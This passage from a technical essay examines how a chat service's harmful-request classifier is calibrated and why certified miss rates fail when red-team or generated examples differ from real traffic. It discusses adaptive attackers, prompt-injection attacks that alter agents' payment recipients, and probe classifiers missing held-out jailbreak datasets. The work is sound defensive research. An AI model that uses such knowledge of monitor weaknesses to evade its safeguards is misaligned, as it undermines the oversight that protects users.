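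A kind of harmful example that is present but too rare in the calibration set causes a milder version of the same problem. To address this, the service can calibrate a threshold for each kind and use the lowest for all requests. If the one-sided condition holds within each kind, the limit on the miss rate holds for each kind and for any mixture. But Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* that new attack methods keep appearing after deployment, and that calibrating on several known sources covers only those sources and their mixtures.

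The argument clearly works when testers start with a random sample of real harmful requests and reword each one. They keep the new version if it scores lower on the current classifier and the original if it doesn't. Each calibration score is then at or below the score of the real request it came from, so calibration positives fall below any threshold at least as often as real ones do. This requires no assumption about the shape of the tail, and kinds of harm are missing only by chance. The service could calibrate on the original requests instead, but the reworded ones leave a margin for users who later learn to phrase things more carefully.

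Without such a sample, a broad red-team exercise against the current classifier still gives some reason to expect the threshold to be cautious. But I would not call the result a certified miss rate until someone has compared low-scoring real positives with low-scoring red-team positives.

### Many prompts from a few ideas

So far we have assumed that the calibration examples are independent, but red-team and generated examples rarely are. Suppose testers start from 20 ideas for fraud and reword each one 50 times. The service then has 1,000 positives, about ten times what it needs for a 1% miss-rate target, and the rule sets the threshold at the 10th smallest score.

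Now suppose the classifier's score depends only on the idea, so all 50 versions of an idea get the same score. The ten smallest scores all belong to the idea the classifier handles worst, so a request based on a new idea gets through if it scores below all 20 old ideas. If the new idea is exchangeable with the old ones, the chance of this is 1/21, or 4.8%, nearly five times the target.

Wording usually has some effect on whether the classifier misses a prompt. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent prompts would carry as much information about the miss rate as these 1,000 do. It divides 1,000 by 1 + 49r, where r is the correlation between two versions of the same idea in whether the classifier misses them. The result is about 93 when r is 0.2 and 20 when r is 1.

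Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, studied grouped data of this type, such as repeated observations on the same patients. One of their remedies is to calibrate on one randomly drawn example from each group. With 20 ideas this leaves 20 positives, so the smallest nonzero limit on the miss rate for a new idea is 1/21, however many rewordings each idea has.

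Throwing away 980 of the 1,000 prompts makes the threshold depend heavily on which 20 the service draws. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep every prompt but give each idea the same total weight, which is 1/21 when there are 20 ideas. They treat the remaining 1/21, or 4.76%, as a certain miss, which leaves only 0.24 percentage points of a 5% target. Each prompt weighs about 0.095 points, so at most two of the 1,000 can score below the threshold, compared with 49 under the ordinary rule.

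This guarantee applies to a request that comes from a new idea, with every idea equally likely to supply it. If one scam accounts for half of all fraud requests, equal weights give the wrong mix. The ideas must also be exchangeable, so 20 ideas from one tester may be a poor guide to what users will think of. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) distinguishes predicting an example in a new group from predicting another example in a group already observed. A thousand prompts may be plenty for new rewordings of the same 20 ideas, but users can make requests based on other ideas.

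*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) gives an example involving false alarms. It calibrated a detector on legitimate replies from two language models, with a threshold that raised no alarms on 192 calibration replies per model. If new replies were exchangeable with these, the average false-alarm rate would be at most about 0.5%. With new request templates and source formats, the detector flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. Templates and formats changed together, so we can't tell which caused the increase.

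### Examples from a simulator

Robotics researchers have also used synthetic calibration data. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, calibrated two warning systems, one for drivers and one for a robot gripper. Both relied on predictions about what would happen next, but only the driving system was calibrated on real outcomes.

In the driving experiment, a forecasting model predicted where nearby road users would move, and the system raised an alarm if the predicted distance was too small. Each calibration example paired a forecast with what happened on the road. A positive was a case where another road user actually came too close. Trajectories from the same scene are correlated, so Luo and colleagues sampled one per scene, much like drawing one prompt per idea.

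The guarantee limits the chance of a missed warning to e + 1/(M + 1), where e is a chosen setting and M is the number of unsafe calibration examples. With 49 such examples and e at 5%, the limit is 7%. On a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, with 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the average miss rate over 100 random splits stayed within the limit, and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%.

Inaccurate forecasts, like a poor classifier, only add false alarms. The limit on misses requires only that the new pair of forecast and outcome be exchangeable with the calibration pairs.

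The gripper experiment used a neural network that predicts whether a grasp will succeed. Both the calibration and the test examples came from Dex-Net 4.0, a dataset of synthetic objects. With e at 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. Luo and colleagues didn't test the system on a physical robot, so the guarantee covers further grasps from the same dataset.

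The limit carries over to a warehouse robot only if the network rates the robot's failed grasps as promising no more often than it did the synthetic failures. This is the same one-sided condition as before, with the scores reversed because a high score here means a safe grasp. The condition could fail if, for example, a shiny bag produces a misleading camera image, the network confidently predicts success, and the synthetic objects include nothing similar.

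The chat service can use a language model to help score requests or to write the harmful examples used for calibration. If the model helps score requests, its mistakes cause false alarms, but the miss-rate limit still holds. If it writes the calibration examples, whether the limit holds depends on how those examples compare with real ones. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting new data when conditions change, since about 50 unsafe examples are enough. The chat service would still have to label about 50,000 messages to find that many.

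### Attackers who respond to the threshold

Even the one-sided condition assumes that the next harmful request doesn't depend on the threshold. An attacker who notices which requests the service refuses and adjusts the next one breaks this assumption.

An attacker who simply keeps trying raises the miss rate per attack but not per request. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker learns from refusals, later requests are more likely to get through than earlier ones, and the miss rate per request can also exceed its limit.

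Recalibrating on the successful attacks doesn't restore exchangeability, because those attacks were responses to the old threshold. When the service lowers the threshold, attackers adapt again, and their new requests have a different distribution of scores from those in the calibration set. No fixed calibration set can be exchangeable with requests that change whenever the threshold does.

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) measured a related effect in systems where several language models exchange answers. Someone who controls the other models' messages can use them to put pressure on a model's answers. Under this pressure, coverage on the targeted subgroup fell from 87% to 47%, even though overall coverage could still look acceptable. Recalibrating on examples collected under the same pressure restored coverage, but a defender usually can't get such examples in advance, and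 the recalibrated system sent nearly every case to a higher level of review.

A service can still make a narrower claim by stating what it assumes attackers can do. It might treat each attack of up to ten attempts as one example and use the lowest score from those attempts as the attack's score. If real attackers stay within ten attempts and reach low scores no more often than the testers did, the one-sided condition holds for attacks. The testers would need to get the same feedback from the classifier as attackers do and use it at least as well.

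*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which develops certified guards for AI agents that use software tools, limits its claim in a similar way. It allows for attacks by a declared adversary with bounded power, but not for arbitrary changes in the inputs. It also warns that an agent's situation can drift during a task, which can break exchangeability between steps even without an attacker.

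## How the wrong source of examples biases the certified miss rate

If real harmful requests tend to score lower than the calibration examples, the service will miss more than the certified 5% of them. The true miss rate is F(t), the share of real harmful requests that score below the threshold t. If G(t) is the same share for examples from the calibration source, the bias is F(t) − G(t).

When the bias is positive, more harmful requests get through than the service calculated. When it is negative, the threshold is lower than it needs to be, so the service flags harmless messages it could have let pass.

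### The gap at the threshold

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that any kind of mismatch matters only through its effect on the scores, so one formula for the bias covers every kind. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) calls the absolute value of this bias the pointwise coverage gap. A safety team also needs the sign, which shows whether the classifier misses too much fraud or flags too many recipes.

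Suppose scores are normal with standard deviation 1 in both groups, with a mean of 2.5 for calibration examples and 2 for real positives. This difference is modest, since a random calibration example would score higher than a random real positive 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

A threshold of about 0.86 misses 5% of the calibration examples but 12.6% of real positives, so the certified miss rate is 7.6 percentage points too low. If users send 1,000 fraud requests a month, about 126 get through instead of the expected 50.

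The two groups differ most at a score of 2.25, where 59.9% of real positives are lower but only 40.1% of calibration positives. That gap of 19.7 points has no effect on the service, because its threshold is nowhere near 2.25. (A limit based on total variation distance has to allow for the full 19.7 points, so it will be much looser than necessary here.)

A difference in spread can also cause bias, as with the red-team examples that scored lower on average but had fewer very low scores. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a number with a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. If the model's errors are centred on zero both during calibration and afterwards, but are typically 10% larger afterwards, the range contains the true value only about 87% of the time.

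### Stricter targets

A service worried about the bias might respond by choosing a stricter target. This does reduce the number of missed requests, but it makes the calculated limit less accurate relative to its size:

| Target miss rate | Threshold | True miss rate | Bias | True rate divided by target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 21.7% | 11.7 points | 2.2 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 12.6% | 7.6 points | 2.5 |
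| 1% | 0.17 | 3.4% | 2.4 points | 3.4 |
| 0.1% | −0.59 | 0.48% | 0.38 points | 4.8 |

The bias arises because low scores are more common among real positives than in the calibration source, increasingly so as the score falls. The density ratio, which is how many times more common a score is among real positives than in the calibration source, is 2.0 at a score of 0.86, 2.8 at 0.17 and 4.1 at −0.59.

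The last column of the table is the average density ratio over the calibration-source scores below the threshold. A stricter target lowers the threshold, which removes the highest scores from the average. Those scores have the smallest density ratios, so the average goes up.

In principle, a service could use the table to choose the nominal target that gives the true miss rate it wants. For example, a nominal target of 1.6% would give a true miss rate of 5%. But the service would have to know how far apart the two groups are, and strict targets would need far more data. A true miss rate of 0.1% would require a nominal target of about 0.017%, which would take roughly 6,000 calibration positives instead of 999.

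The ratio has a limit under some mismatches. Suppose each kind of fraud request has the same distribution of scores in the calibration source as among users, and only the proportions differ. If romance scams make up 5% of the calibration source and 20% of users' requests, and no other kind is more than four times as common among users, the true miss rate can't be more than four times G(t), however strict the target. The ratio has no such limit for the two normal distributions, or when the calibration set leaves out a kind of harm altogether.

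### A kind of harm that the calibration set lacks

Let w be the share of real positives that belong to the missing kind. The true miss rate is then

(1 − w) × (miss rate on familiar kinds) + w × (miss rate on the missing kind).

Suppose 80% of users' fraud requests resemble the calibration examples, and the classifier misses 5% of these. The other 20% are of a kind that nobody tried when creating the examples, and the classifier misses 40% of those. Its overall miss rate on fraud is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%, or 12%, and two-thirds of the misses are requests of the untried kind.

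Even if the classifier caught every familiar request, the service would still miss 8% of all fraud requests, all of them of the kind missing from the examples.

As the target gets stricter, the true miss rate exceeds it by a larger factor, and the missing kind makes up more of the misses. Suppose the familiar requests have the calibration scores from the example above, with mean 2.5, and the missing kind also has normal scores with standard deviation 1. If the classifier misses 40% of the missing kind at the 5% threshold, the mean score for that kind must be about 1.1. With a 1% target, the true miss rate is 4.3%, and 81% of the missed requests are of the missing kind. With a 0.1% target, the true miss rate is 0.97%, nearly ten times the target, and the missing kind accounts for 92% of the misses, so the calibration set provides hardly any information about the requests that get through.

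Separate thresholds for each kind of harmful request only partly help, even for the kinds that have examples. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes two errors that can affect a group of patients. The first comes from pooling the group with others whose scores differ, and the second from changes in the group's own scores between calibration and deployment. Separate thresholds remove the first error, but neither pooled nor separate calibration controls the second. Similarly, a threshold set on generated phishing requests will still be biased if users' phishing requests score lower.

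### What more examples do

A team that doubts its calibration set may be tempted to generate more examples, since that costs almost nothing. With the normal scores above and a 5% target, this is what happens to the true miss rate:

| Calibration positives (n) | Average true miss rate | Range for nine in ten calibration sets | Chance that the true rate is 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 11.6% | 1.1% to 29% | 26% |
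| 199 | 12.5% | 7.8% to 17.8% | 0.15% |
| 999 | 12.6% | 10.4% to 14.9% | Practically zero |

More examples make the threshold more consistent, but it settles at a value where the true miss rate is around 12.6%. A service has about a one in four chance of meeting its target by luck with only 19 examples, and no chance with 999.

Ramos and colleagues explain the pattern in general terms. For independent, continuous calibration scores, the share of the calibration source below the threshold follows the usual beta distribution, whatever the real requests look like. The mismatch determines which value of F(t) corresponds to each value of G(t), and this relationship doesn't depend on n. In their example with larger errors after calibration, they compared sets of 50, 200 and 1,000 calibration points and found that the gap in coverage hardly depended on the number of points.

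The high-confidence version of the rule has the same problem. With 199 positives from the right source, setting t at the 5th smallest score keeps the true miss rate within 5% for about 97% of calibration sets. In our example, where the positives come from the wrong source, it does so for only 21%.

### Sampling error and wrong labels

A threshold can miss its target because of the source, because of luck or because of wrong labels, and each has a different remedy.

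Suppose a set of 199 calibration examples puts the threshold at 1.0. Then 6.7% of the calibration source and 15.9% of real positives score below it, so the true miss rate is 10.9 points above the 5% target. Luck accounts for 1.7 of those points, because this set happened to contain too few low scores. The other 9.2 come from the difference between the calibration source and real positives. The team sees neither part of the error, only that nine of its 199 examples scored below the threshold, as the rule intends.

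Labelling errors can bias the certified miss rate even if every example comes from real traffic. Suppose the service draws messages at random, but its reviewers overlook half of the fraud requests that score below 1, perhaps because these read like ordinary business letters. The labelled positives then include too few low scores, and a threshold meant to miss 5% of real positives misses 9.2%. Adding a second reviewer would help more than improving the text generator, which would have no effect on this error.

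An experiment by Siahkali and colleagues shows the difference between a wrong source and wrong labels. They trained a classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and had it return a set of digits meant to include the right one 80% of the time. They then altered the images' appearance and added noise. At a middling level of noise:

- Calibration on the original, clean images gave 37% coverage.
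- Calibration on noisy images, with the classifier's own guesses as labels, gave 51%.
- Calibration on noisy images with correct labels gave 80%.

Calibrating on noisy images removed the mismatch in source, but coverage was still far too low until the labels were also correct. Using the classifier's own guesses as labels made it look too good, because its first choice always gets its best score. A service would make a similar mistake if it let its classifier decide which messages count as fraud.

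The same experiment shows that a bad classifier and a biased threshold are separate problems. At the strongest noise level, calibrating on correctly labelled noisy images restored 80% coverage, but the sets contained 5.5 of the ten digits on average because the classifier could tell so little from the images. For a fraud screen, the equivalent would be a valid limit on misses with a very high false-alarm rate.

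### The cost of excess caution

In the reverse mismatch, real positives have mean 3, the calibration scores still have mean 2.5, and harmless messages have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every score is one point higher than in the earlier example of an over-cautious threshold, so the rates are the same, with 1.6% misses and 19.6% false alarms. A threshold that met the 5% target exactly would have produced 8.8% false alarms. Keeping misses 3.4 points below the target therefore adds 10.8 points of false alarms.

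On a service with a million messages a month, of which 1,000 are fraud requests, the lower threshold catches 34 more fraud requests but causes about 108,000 extra false alarms. That is about 3,200 false alarms for each additional fraud request caught.

Flagging nearly 200,000 messages a month might be justified if the harm were grave enough. If so, the service should choose a 1.6% target openly rather than end up there because its testers wrote hard examples. It also doesn't know it has a margin unless someone measures it. Staff who can't review that many messages may raise the threshold by hand, after which the certified limit no longer applies.

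The margin may also cover the wrong kinds of request. A threshold low enough to catch nearly all phishing requests still misses an unfamiliar kind of harmful request if the classifier scores it below that threshold.

When the bias goes the other way, the team underestimates how many harmless messages it must flag to reach its target miss rate. With real positives at mean 2, the team believes it can miss 5% of users' fraud requests with 19.6% false alarms. Actually achieving a 5% miss rate would require a threshold of 0.36, which would flag 36.1% of harmless messages. A team that knew this might decide to improve the classifier before releasing it.

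These false-alarm figures also depend on where the harmless messages come from, which *Beyond AUROC* treats as a question of "calibration transfer". Whether the actual rate is above or below the target can depend on the classifier as well as the data. *ConformalGuard* set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate on legitimate emails from one archive and tested them on legitimate emails from another. The rate was 2.1% with one scoring model and 0.6% with another.

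### Spectrum bias in medicine

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. They measure a test's sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, so the miss rate is 100% minus the sensitivity. Sensitivity is easiest to measure on patients already known to be ill, but these patients are often more obviously ill than the people doctors will later test.

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a diagnostic test can appear better than it is if a study includes too narrow a range of patients with and without the disease. This problem became known as spectrum bias. One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein associated with some cancers. They argued that better study design might have prevented the early optimism about the test and the disappointment that followed.

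*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why a test's measured accuracy depends on who is tested. Errors mostly affect people whose true condition is close to the cut-off. A pregnancy test would therefore appear more accurate among women at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

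They also simulated two populations in which 20% of people had a disease. In one, people's true values formed a continuous range, with many near the cut-off, and the test missed 15% of the ill. In the other, the ill and the healthy formed well-separated groups, and the test missed 2%. The simulation shows how the mechanism works but not how large the effect usually is.

*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) reports a measured example from 366 consecutive adults with suspected urinary tract infections at an urban emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before any test results were available, clinicians recorded how likely they thought an infection was. Laboratory staff who didn't know these estimates then ran a quick dipstick test and a culture, with the culture serving as the correct answer.

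The dipstick missed 8% of infections among the 107 patients whom clinicians thought more likely than not to have one, and who often had typical symptoms. It missed 44% among the other 259 patients. The second figure is imprecise, but the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Both groups had the same test, laboratory and clinic, so this is good evidence that a miss rate measured on typical cases can greatly understate the miss rate on less typical ones.

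Galleri, a blood test that looks for signs of more than 50 types of cancer, gives a real example of the mixture formula. According to *Understanding the Landscape of Multi-Cancer Detection Tests*, it detected 51.5% of cancers in a validation study of 2,823 people already known to have the disease. It detected 16.8% of cancers at stage I, 40.4% at stage II, 77.0% at stage III and 90.1% at stage IV. If 50% of the cancers in a screened population were at stage I, 25% at stage II, 15% at stage III and 10% at stage IV, the same test would detect 39% of them.

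These examples compare groups of patients within one study, but other researchers have compared the results of different study designs. In a case-control study, researchers recruit ill people and healthy people separately, while in a cohort study they test everyone in whom doctors suspect the disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* says that the patients in case-control studies tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity. It cites a 1999 review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 diagnostic studies, in which case-control designs overestimated test performance threefold.

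That figure refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in ill people divided by the odds in healthy people, so it doesn't mean that the miss rate was three times as high in ordinary patients. If a study reported a 5% miss rate and the entire threefold error came from its choice of ill patients, the true miss rate would be 13.6%. But part of the error may come from the unusually healthy comparison group, which affects the false alarm rate rather than the miss rate.

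Later reviews that report sensitivity directly give mixed results. In the pooled results of *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection*, tests for IgM antibodies missed 6.9% of infections in case-control studies and 16.8% in studies that were at least partly cohorts. Tests for IgG antibodies missed nearly the same share in both groups, 5.0% and 5.7% respectively. The studies also differed in other ways, so their design may not explain the whole IgM gap.

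*Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found no material change in its overall results when it excluded four studies that had recruited separate controls. The remaining five gave a pooled sensitivity of 80% (95% confidence interval 59% to 92%). With so few studies, this comparison could easily miss a moderate bias.

The medical evidence shows that the choice of positives can more than double a miss rate, but we can't use it to predict the size or even the direction of the bias for a fraud classifier. Clear-cut generated examples resemble the severe cases in a case-control study, while red-team examples are more like patients whom doctors had failed to diagnose.

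When a service sets its threshold using examples from the wrong source, the bias changes which requests get through. In the example with real scores at mean 2, the threshold should be 0.36, but calibration sets it at 0.86, so the service misses 76 more of every 1,000 fraud requests. With a dipstick whose cut-off is already fixed, a study of unusually ill patients makes the reported miss rate too low but doesn't change which infections the test misses.

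## Testing the match between sources, before and after release

The service can't detect bias in a calibration set from that set alone, because the rule leaves the same number of examples below the threshold wherever they came from. To find out whether the threshold suits users' requests, it has to compare its sources with one another and then with real traffic. It can run four checks before release and continue monitoring afterwards.

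### Leave one source out

The team sets the threshold using examples from all but one of its sources, then measures the miss rate on the source it left out. It repeats this until it has left out each source once, and reports the highest miss rate.

Suppose the chat service has 200 positives from each of four sources and a 5% target. Each time it calibrates on 600 positives, so the threshold is the 30th smallest score:

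| Source left out | Threshold set on the other three | Missed in the source left out | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | 0.22 | 1 of 200 | 0.5% |
| Public dataset | 0.25 | 2 of 200 | 1% |
| Human red-teaming | 0.37 | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| Incident file | 0.72 | 44 of 200 | 22% |

The worst of the four results is 22%, more than four times the target, with a range of roughly 17% to 28% from sampling error alone. Their average is only 7.1%, which would make the problem look mild.

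If the service then calibrates on all 800 positives, the threshold is about 0.37, and 39 of them (just under 5%) score below it. But 25 of those 39 come from the incident file. The service still misses 12.5% of examples of that kind, because adding a hard source to the pool helps only in proportion to its size.

The 22% isn't an upper limit on the miss rate for users. If users' requests were a fifth source of the same sort, they would have a one in five chance of being harder than all four. They could also be much easier than the incident file, which starts from failures. After a bad result, the team should therefore find out which source users' requests resemble. A good result means little if the sources are near copies of one another, for example because the team seeded its text generator with the red team's ideas. The team should leave such sources out together.

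In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) ran this check on a safeguard for AI agents that use tools. Text hidden in a web page or message can change a value the agent fills in when it makes a payment or sends an email. Such text can legitimately shape the body of an email, but it should never determine the recipient or the account. The safeguard scores each value by how closely it resembles the untrusted text rather than the user's request, and lets low-scoring values through.

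The team calibrated on three sets of tools, such as banking and travel, and tested on a fourth. They repeated this for each choice of the fourth set and each of six language models, giving 24 combinations. The target was for at most 2% of recipients and accounts to be both tampered with and let through. This is a share of all recipients and accounts, but attackers had targeted 85% to 94% of them, so it is close to a miss rate. Using a separate conformal threshold for each role, such as recipient or email body, met the target in all 24 combinations, with a worst result of 1.5%, while using a single conformal threshold for all roles met it in 12.

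This is good evidence for giving a dangerous kind of input its own threshold. However, the separate thresholds were robust partly because they were strict. In other tests with new models and attacks, they let through no altered recipients or accounts, but blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless values. Rahman and colleagues therefore describe the results on new tools as empirical, and claim a guarantee only where calibration and test values are exchangeable.

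### Leave the source out of training too

In the four-source example, the classifier stays the same and only the threshold changes. If the developers trained the classifier on other examples from the same four sources, its training data included the source that the team leaves out, and the check's results will look too good. For a stricter check, the team would retrain the classifier without that source.

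Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran this test on 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in data to hijack an agent, and ordinary harmless text. The classifiers were linear probes, simple models that calculate a harm score from a language model's internal activations.

The usual test for such a classifier is cross-validation, which splits every dataset at random, so the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. Fomin compared this with training on all datasets but one and testing on the one left out. He measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with the dataset held out, so the share of pairs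 ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts, so the results on them are miss rates. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, with probes on Llama-3.1-8B, they were:

| Dataset left out | Prompts | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 1.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 9.2% |
| Mosscap | 10,114 | 20.6% |
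| LLMail | 9,998 | 28.6% |
| Yanismiraoui | 1,034 | 44.2% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 57.2% |

The probe missed six times as large a share of HarmBench as of AdvBench, although both consist of harmful requests. A good result with one language model also doesn't guarantee a good result with another. The miss rate on InjecAgent, a set of attacks on tool-using agents, was 1.1% with Llama-3.1-8B and 100% with Qwen-3.5-2B.

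These figures measure more than a calibration gap. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a fall in AUC means the retrained classifier has become worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. Recalibration can bring the miss rate back to 5%, but only with more false alarms. A team can separate the two effects by measuring the retrained classifier at two thresholds. The first is set on the other sources, and the team checks how far the miss rate on the left-out source exceeds the limit. The second is set on the left-out source itself, and the false-alarm rate shows what share of harmless prompts the classifier would flag if it met the target there.

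Retraining takes minutes per dataset for a linear probe, but it could take too much compute for a large fine-tuned classifier. Fomin warns that datasets built by similar methods will make the gap look smaller than it will be in deployment. He merged two of his because both came from attacks on the same password-guarding prompts.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for drops like these. The study found that probes learn trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions rather than harmful meaning, and that simple methods based on short word sequences performed about as well. A fraud classifier that relied on such cues would give a high score to a red-team file full of the word "phishing" and a low score to a message in which a user pastes half an email and asks for a more urgent ending.

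Fomin is more careful about the cause. He found 14 features that helped his probe only when particular datasets were in the training data. Removing them changed the AUC by just 0.1 points because other features made up for them. He also tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources. The best improved results on held-out datasets by 0.7 points, so for now a team should expect to measure this gap rather than remove it.

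### Leave out the latest period

A service can also treat time periods as sources, for example by calibrating on requests up to June and testing on those from July. A random split of the same requests would hide any change between the two periods.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested both kinds of split on systems that extract information, answer questions or classify text. Each system answers only when its confidence score reaches a threshold, and the target limits the error rate among those answers. With an ordinary split, none of the 51 configurations that the standard method certified exceeded its target, and over five repetitions only one of 261 did. When the calibration data came earlier than the test data, by publication date or position in the source, fixed thresholds exceeded their target in 15 of 25 configurations. The two results cover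 different sets of configurations, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

Kotte also calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, and fixed thresholds failed in 14 of 16 cases. This looks even worse partly because the targets were hard. The limit was a 10% error rate, but the models got between 40% and 84% of the new data wrong.

Suppose a system answers a share p of its inputs and gets at most 10% of those answers wrong. Errors on answered inputs then make up at most 0.1p of all inputs, and errors on declined inputs at most 1 − p. If the model is wrong on 40% of inputs, 0.4 can't exceed 0.1p + 1 − p, so p is at most two-thirds and the system has to decline at least a third of its inputs. If the model is wrong on 84%, the system has to decline at least 82%. These minimums apply to any threshold, and a system with an imperfect confidence score would have to decline more.

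A fraud screen can always meet its miss-rate target by flagging everything, so a classifier too weak for the target will show up in the false alarms. Before blaming a failed check on the calibration set, the team should calculate what share of harmless messages the screen would have to flag to reach a 5% miss rate on the new source. If that share is 60%, the team needs a better classifier.

### Compare the low tails

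Leaving out a source gives one miss rate at one threshold. To see whether the result depends on the choice of threshold, the team can compare the share of each source that scores below several thresholds. These should cover the range where the threshold is likely to fall, roughly the 2nd to the 10th percentile of the calibration scores, because the one-sided condition has to hold there.

Comparing averages would be misleading, as the example of tightly bunched red-team scores showed. The common Kolmogorov–Smirnov test isn't much better, because it measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, which is usually near the middle, far from the threshold.

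The low tail contains few examples, so this comparison needs many positives from each source. If 10 of 200 positives from one source and 20 of 200 from another score below the threshold, the second source has twice the observed miss rate, but the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The team needs about 435 independent positives from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference when the true miss rates are 5% and 10%.

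The team should also read the twenty or so lowest-scoring examples from each source. If the kinds of fraud differ between sources, the tails match only by coincidence, and retraining may break the match.

### Train a model to tell the sources apart

The team can also train a model to predict which source a positive came from. This check needs no real positives if the team is comparing its own sources, and it can reveal differences nobody thought to look for.

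The team must measure the model's accuracy on examples it wasn't trained on, because a model can learn to sort its training examples correctly even when the groups don't differ. In a control experiment in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) randomly split harmless prompts into groups of 300 and 200. A model using 768 numbers per prompt assigned 94% of its training examples to the right group, but on new examples its AUC was 0.53, about the same as guessing.

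Even if a model can reliably tell two sources apart, the safety classifier's miss rates on them may not differ much. If the sources supply equal numbers of examples and the model identifies an example's source with accuracy A, the total variation distance between the sources is at least 2A − 1. At 95% accuracy, that is at least 0.9, so the miss rates could in principle differ by 90 percentage points. But the model may be relying on something that the safety classifier ignores, such as whether a request ends with a full stop.

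For Fomin's datasets, how easily a dataset could be recognized was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell when it was held out. All the datasets were easy to recognize. A model identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time from sparse-autoencoder features, which re-express a language model's activations as a large set of mostly inactive components, and 89.1% of the time from the raw activations. But across the six datasets with official test sets, holding a dataset out lowered accuracy by anywhere from 1.2 to 25.4 points.

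In Fomin's experiment, some of the information that identified the dataset was evidently more than formatting and also useful for recognizing harm. Fomin removed from the activations the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. Average performance on held-out datasets got worse by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of attacks and fell by 34.4 points on another.

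Failure to tell the sources apart can also be falsely reassuring. In the earlier example, a fifth of users' fraud requests were of a kind missing from the calibration set, which raised the miss rate from 5% to 12%. If the rest looked exactly like the calibration examples, even a perfect model could identify the source correctly only 60% of the time, and a team might read that as close to guessing.

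The model is most useful for deciding what to examine next. If it relies on language, length or the presence of pasted text, the team can split its positives by that feature and compare the miss rates. If it relies on punctuation, the team can correct the punctuation, score the examples again and see whether any fall below the threshold.

### Check the threshold on real positives

Comparisons between red-team and synthetic sources can't establish the miss rate for users' requests. The service needs real harmful requests that weren't used to train or choose the classifier or set its threshold. These requests also have to come from a random audit or another process that doesn't depend on the classifier, which rules out the review queue.

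Suppose the service finds 30 such positives and the classifier flags them all. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 9.5%, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is 9.5%. With one miss among the 30, the limit is 14.9%, and with two it is 19.5%.

Thirty positives can still expose a large bias. With the 12.6% miss rate from the example of a wrong source, the chance of seeing no misses is only 1.8%. But they can't confirm a 5% target, which takes more:

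| Misses found | Real positives needed to show a miss rate of at most 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

To be likely to pass, a classifier needs a true miss rate well below the target. At a true miss rate of 1%, it has only a 55% chance of flagging all 59 positives. The team should therefore choose the number of positives in advance. The 95% confidence level no longer holds if the team keeps adding positives until the result looks good, or lowers the threshold after a miss and tests on the same requests again.

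Finding even 59 real positives means reviewing about 59,000 messages. Combining a few real positives with many synthetic ones can reduce the number of real ones needed, but some are still necessary.

### A production test with eight positives

Testing on real traffic isn't enough if the sample contains hardly any positives. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025), in *Backprompting*, trained detectors for health advice in language models' answers. To make realistic training text, they took an existing passage, asked a language model what question it might answer, and had the model answer that question. They tested four versions of the detector on 5,000 samples of production data at IBM, only eight of which contained health advice.

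They reported accuracy and the false-positive rate for each version, but not the miss rate. The two figures add up to exactly 100% for two versions, and to 99.94% and 99.98% for the others. The sum would be close to 100% whatever the miss rate, because missing all eight positives would lower accuracy by only 0.16 points. A detector that never flagged anything would have been 99.84% accurate, better than all four versions.

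The missing miss rates can be worked out from the rounded figures by subtracting false alarms from all errors:

| Training | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Errors | False alarms | Misses out of 8 |
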